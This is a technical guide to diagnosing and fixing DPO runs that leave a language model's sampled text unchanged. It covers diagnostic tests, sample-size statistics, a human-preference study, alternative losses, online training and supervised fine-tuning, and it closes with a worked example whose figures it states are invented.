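When DPO doesn't change what a model writes on new prompts, its answers to the training prompts may not have changed either, so limited transfer may not be the cause. A developer can usually narrow down the cause with a few hundred stored preference pairs, a few hundred sampled answers and the reference model for comparison.

### Tests that separate the causes

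| Test | Result | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score stored pairs with the adapter merged and unmerged | Margins shrink after the merge | Rounding in the merge |
| Sample on training prompts, then on new ones | Wanted behaviour appears only on training prompts | Limited transfer |
| Log chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately | Both barely move | Too little training |
| | Chosen answer loses probability | Likelihood displacement |
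| Compare reward accuracy with ranking accuracy | Reward accuracy is high, ranking accuracy is close to the reference model's | Shift too small to reverse the reference model's order |
| Plot the log-probability change by token position | Opening tokens gain little, later ones supply most of the total | Late tokens produce the margin |
| Supply the first few tokens of the chosen answer | Reference and trained model both go on to show the behaviour | Only the opening stands in the way |
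| | Neither model does | The model can't produce the behaviour, or strongly resists it |
| Score length-matched and same-source pairs | Accuracy falls towards 50% | Dataset artefact |

The merge test comes first because a developer who scores one model and samples from another will misread the results of every later test. The next test is to sample on the training prompts. If the behaviour is missing there too, poor transfer isn't the main problem.

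Dividing the logged rewards by beta gives the change in each answer's log-probability. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways the margin can grow. Both answers can become more probable, both can become less probable, or the rejected answer can become less probable while the chosen one holds steady or becomes more probable. In the paper's runs with Pythia-2.8B, DPO often made both answers less probable. The pattern can change after early training, so the whole curve is more useful than its last value. If both answers become more probable, the model may mostly have learned something they share, such as their format.

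Ranking accuracy should be compared with the reference model's, preferably on pairs of answers of similar length. If the two are almost the same while reward accuracy is 95%, DPO has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one in nearly every pair, but rarely by enough to correct the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. This is only weak evidence about what the model writes, because it may never write anything like either answer.

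For the position plot, the developer averages the change in log-probability at each token position over all the chosen answers, then compares the opening's gain with the gain it needs to become likely. An opening with a probability of 1% needs to gain 3.9 nats to reach 50%. If it gained 0.3 nats while the later tokens gained 9 nats in total, the margin is real but has little effect on sampling.

The test with supplied opening tokens needs to be run on the model both before and after DPO, because a model without safety training may also refuse once it is given the opening of a refusal, as the Llama-2 base model did. If only the DPO-trained model continues as wanted, DPO has changed the continuation, but the model rarely produces the opening tokens on its own.

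Accuracy can drop on same-source pairs even if the model hasn't learned an artefact, because two answers from one model are often harder to tell apart. A stricter test uses pairs in which the suspected feature favours the rejected answer, such as pairs whose better answer is shorter. Accuracy well below 50% on those pairs is much harder to explain without the artefact.

A run can have several of these problems at once, so it makes sense to repeat the tests after fixing one of them.

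### How many samples are enough

If a behaviour has a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing it in none of $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No successes in 300 samples puts the rate below about 1%. The limit is 9.5% with 30 samples and 0.1% with 3,000.

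The samples have to be independent. Three hundred answers to one prompt give a good estimate for that prompt but little information about others. With ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 5%. With greedy decoding, repeating a prompt produces the same answer, so each sample needs a new prompt.

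Comparing two models takes more samples than showing that a behaviour is rare. A developer needs about 770 samples from each model to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% takes about 75 from each.

For very small changes, reading the probability of the opening tokens directly takes less compute than sampling outputs. It needs one pass through the model per prompt and has no sampling noise. But the developer has to add up the probabilities of all the openings that lead to the behaviour, and check with a few continuations that they do.

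### Held-out accuracy against human judgement

Some goals, such as general helpfulness, can't be measured with a simple rate, so someone has to compare the answers. *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* compared answers from five versions of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small chat model. Four were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs and the fifth is the original model, though the study calls all five DPO recipes.

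An AI agent based on Claude searched for good recipes by editing the training script and checking reward accuracy on held-out pairs. It found recipes A and B on its own in 50 experiments. A researcher then asked what it hadn't tried, and it proposed LoRA and a filter that kept only pairs with a large difference in score. That produced recipes C and D, which differ in LoRA rank (32 and 64).

The researchers recruited 305 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. The participants made 1,507 blind comparisons on 50 everyday prompts, about 150 for each of the ten possible pairs of models. The table leaves out ties.

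| Model | Held-out reward accuracy | Wins against the untrained model | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe A | 46.4% | 52.7% | 44–61% |
| Recipe B | 49.2% | 52.1% | 43–61% |
| Recipe C | 62.8% | 66.4% | 58–74% |
| Recipe D | 64.8% | 59.7% | 51–68% |

Reward accuracy looks more useful here for comparing recipes with the original than for comparing them with each other. The two recipes with clearly higher accuracy were also the only two that people clearly preferred to the original. But C won only 51.2% of its direct comparisons with B, and D won 46.4%, although their reward accuracies were 14 and 16 points higher than B's. Neither result differs reliably from a tie.

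The study's data don't support its conclusion that people preferred C to D, the recipe with the higher accuracy, or its description of the two as statistically separable. D won 52.1% of their direct comparisons, with an interval from 43% to 61%. The study also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between accuracy and human preference over the four recipes, but a random ordering of four items would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six.

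It also treats the untrained model's 50% accuracy as a baseline that recipes A and B failed to reach. But an untrained model's margins are all zero, so the 50% is a convention rather than a measurement. A and B gave a positive margin to slightly fewer than half of the held-out pairs, which doesn't mean their answers got worse.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because three people rated each pair of answers and the calculation treats their ratings as independent. Recipes C and D changed both the training method and the data, so the study doesn't show which change helped. Still, some failures were obvious from the text alone. When asked for a haiku about autumn, the model trained with recipe D repeated the same few lines until the answer broke off, and all three raters preferred the answer from recipe B's model. People chose the model with the lower accuracy in 24 of 40 cases on prompts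 about emotional tone, but only 21 of 72 on personal advice.

### Losses that protect the chosen answer

If the logs show likelihood displacement, the developer can change how the loss treats the two answers. The simplest way is to add a supervised loss on the chosen answer, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \ell_\theta(y_w)$$

The upward push on the chosen answer then has a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin}) + \alpha$. The first term shrinks as the margin grows, while $\alpha$ stays constant. Cho and colleagues note that at common settings ($\beta$ of 0.1, $\alpha$ of 1) the supervised term is at least ten times as strong as the DPO term. In their small test with repeated training, the supervised term drove the chosen answers towards a probability of 100% and took the model far from its reference. A much smaller $\alpha$ may do too little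 to prevent displacement, so $\alpha$ needs tuning.

DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer's implicit reward is negative. In a toy task with four possible answers per prompt, it kept the chosen answer's probability from falling but hardly raised it.

Cho and colleagues propose a bounded loss that replaces the trained model's probability of the rejected answer in the DPO formula with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, the mixed probability can't drop below half its starting value, so suppressing the rejected answer can add at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the relative change. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 1.0 then requires the chosen answer to gain at least 9.3 nats. They also prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer never loses more than half its probability if the loss falls at every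 step.

Their benchmark results for Qwen2.5 models were:

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training on chosen answers only | 23.0 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded loss | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The bounded loss did best in every column, but each figure comes from one run, and IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. The order of the other methods changes from column to column. Both benchmarks grade text that the model generates, so the results are evidence about its output and not just its preference scores, but neither benchmark measures how often a particular trained behaviour appears.

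In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor slightly below 1. This weakens the push to lower the rejected answer's probability, a push that often lowers the chosen answer's probability too. They found that the two answers' gradients pointed in broadly similar directions for 71% of UltraFeedback pairs. A smaller factor gives the chosen answers more probability but lowers reward accuracy.

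DPO-Shift has a large effect on the scores. With a factor of 0.95, the perplexity of held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. The effect on generated text is much less certain. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for which GPT-4o graded the answers, 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama 3-8B and 3 of 16 did for Qwen 2-7B. The best setting scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51 for Llama and 7.04 against 6.88 for Qwen, but picking the best of 16 settings will usually produce some gain by luck. DPO-Shift also did better in a win-rate test when the factor was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's chosen answer and had to favour the response closer to it, which gives an advantage to a method designed to stay near that answer.

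Instead of a fixed factor, Chen, Wu and colleagues adjust the balance during training. Let $r$ be the weight on the chosen answer divided by the weight on the rejected one. For small steps, the chosen answer holds steady or gains while the rejected one holds steady or loses if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, and $\rho$ is their cosine similarity, assumed to be positive. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a dot product of 1.6, $\rho$ is 0.8 and $r$ must lie between 1.6 and 2.5. DPO always uses an $r$ of 1, so both log-probabilities fall. The correction moves $r$ towards $\|v\|/\|u\|$, which is 2 here.

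The correction adds little training time, taking Mistral-7B from 11 hours to about 11.4. That model's average benchmark score rose from 24.3 with ordinary DPO to 36.4 with the correction, but most other losses scored about 36 without it, so the ordinary DPO run seems to have broken the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. In open-ended generation, the corrected Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 70.6%, apparently against the uncorrected version. This is the best sign that the correction can improve sampled text, though it comes from one model and an AI judge.

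These losses are poorly suited to a run in which the chosen answers have already gained probability but the text hasn't changed. DPOP's penalty is zero on every pair whose chosen answer has gained probability, so on those pairs it is the same loss as DPO. Since Manacá-1B's chosen refusals had an average reward of +0.85, DPOP would probably have made little difference there. DPO-Shift and the bounded loss put more emphasis on the chosen answer, but most of its gain can still come from later tokens. The added supervised loss is more promising because its gradient on an improbable opening doesn't shrink as the rest of the answer becomes more probable. None of these comparisons includes the probability of the opening, so this advantage is untested.

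### Lower beta and longer training

If both log-probabilities have barely moved, the first things to change are the learning rate and the number of steps. If the model has moved but the gradient has become small, lowering beta helps because each pair keeps more of its initial gradient weight after the same relative change.

There is little evidence that lowering beta changes the text, and it comes mainly from the informal pirate-speech experiments, where a lower beta also damaged other answers. Neither a lower beta nor longer training makes the loss give opening tokens more weight than later ones, and both can strengthen an artefact. The developer should sample from several checkpoints and stop when the wanted behaviour stops increasing or other answers get worse. Reward accuracy can't serve as the stopping rule because it may reach its maximum long before the text changes.

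### Fresh pairs and online training

Fresh on-policy pairs address artefacts in the existing pairs and their mismatch with the model's own text. In each round, the current model writes several answers per prompt, a judge picks the better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the result. If the current model also becomes the new reference model, all margins restart at zero.

Kim and colleagues analyse this procedure in a simplified model with numerical answers, in which the policy is a normal distribution around a linear prediction. The fraction of the initial error that remains after $t$ rounds is

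$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting model's answers. If $2\sigma_0^2$ equals beta, half of the error remains after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three. Real language models won't follow this formula, but diminishing returns are plausible. The proof also assumes that every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the pairs, which is a real problem when the model almost never shows the wanted behaviour.

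In their UltraFeedback experiment, two rounds with improved answers also led to better generated text, at least by the reward model's scores. The drawback is that in each round the model has to write several new answers per prompt, and the reward model has to score them.

A developer can refresh the pairs more often than once per round. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, in which the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights every $s$ steps, so training is fully online at $s = 1$. A smaller $s$ keeps the pairs closer to what the model currently writes but lets the developer prepare fewer answers in advance.

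Online reinforcement learning rewards the model for the text it has just written. In a comparison by Tang and colleagues, online training gave better answers than offline training. But when Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama to summarise Reddit posts, GRPO, an online method, did worse on those posts than either DPO run.

All these methods need the behaviour to appear at least occasionally. If the model shows it in 0.1% of its answers and writes eight answers per prompt, only 0.8% of prompts will have an example to reward. At a starting rate of 5%, 34% of prompts will.

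### Supervised fine-tuning first

Plain supervised fine-tuning can teach a behaviour that doesn't appear in the model's samples. Of the remedies for unchanged text, it has the clearest measured success. It taught Manacá-1B to refuse nearly all harmful requests, though the model also refused some harmless ones. Supervised training teaches the model everything in the examples, including their style and mistakes, so the training set should include prompts on which the model should behave as before.

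Supervised training can also be combined with DPO. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, supervised training on the chosen answers raised the small Qwen model's IFEval score from 17.1 to 23.0, and DPO then raised it to 25.3. A sensible order is to use supervised examples until the behaviour appears regularly, then preference pairs from the model's own answers to refine when it appears.

### A worked diagnosis

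Suppose a developer wants a customer-service model to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. In each of the 2,000 training pairs, the chosen answer is a 30-token question that opens with "Which", and the rejected answer is a direct reply of about the same length. The developer trains a LoRA adapter for one epoch at a beta of 0.1. The figures are invented.

| Measurement | Reference model | After DPO |
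| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen answer's implicit reward | 0 | +0.9 |
| Rejected answer's implicit reward | 0 | −0.3 |
| Reward accuracy | – | 98% |
| Reward accuracy after merging | – | 98% |
| Reward accuracy, same-source and length-matched pairs | – | 95% |
| Ranking accuracy | 12% | 23% |
| Clarifying questions on 300 training prompts | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of opening with "Which" | 1.0% | 1.65% |
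| Clarifying questions when given the first three chosen tokens | 96% | 97% |

The merge has done no damage, and the high accuracy on same-source, length-matched pairs makes an artefact unlikely. Poor transfer can't be the main problem, because the model rarely asks questions even on its training prompts. The chosen answers have gained 9 nats on average, so displacement isn't the cause.

Ranking accuracy shows that the model still ranks most of the rejected answers above the chosen ones, but the last two rows are more informative. Both models almost always complete the question once they have its first three tokens, so the obstacle is starting it. The log-probability of those three tokens rose by 0.5 nats, while that of the other 29 rose by 8.5 nats in total. The rise from 3 to 5 questions is consistent with the small gain on the opening but could easily be chance. Confirming a rise from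 1% to 1.65% by sampling would take nearly 5,000 answers from each model.

To reach 50%, the opening needs another 3.4 nats. If its share of the total gain stays the same, the whole chosen answer would have to gain another 61 nats, but it can gain at most 36 because its log-probability is now −36. The opening's share could grow as later tokens approach certainty, but the developer has little reason to count on this. DPOP wouldn't help, because the chosen answers have already become more likely. Sampling fresh pairs would be inefficient, since only about one prompt in eight would produce a clarifying question in eight attempts.

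The developer therefore runs supervised fine-tuning on 500 of the clarifying questions, mixed with 500 direct replies to clear requests. The model now asks a question on 132 of the 300 training prompts and on 117 of 300 new ambiguous prompts from the same source. On 300 clear requests, the number of needless questions has risen from 3 to 18.

The model now asks a question 39% of the time on new prompts, so eight samples will include both a question and a direct reply about 98% of the time. This makes on-policy pairs practical. In the next round of DPO, a judge prefers the question for ambiguous requests and the direct reply for clear ones. The developer tracks how often the model asks in each case and keeps the checkpoint with the best balance. The developer doesn't use reward accuracy to choose the checkpoint, because it had already reached 98% when the model asked a question on only 5 of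 300 prompts.
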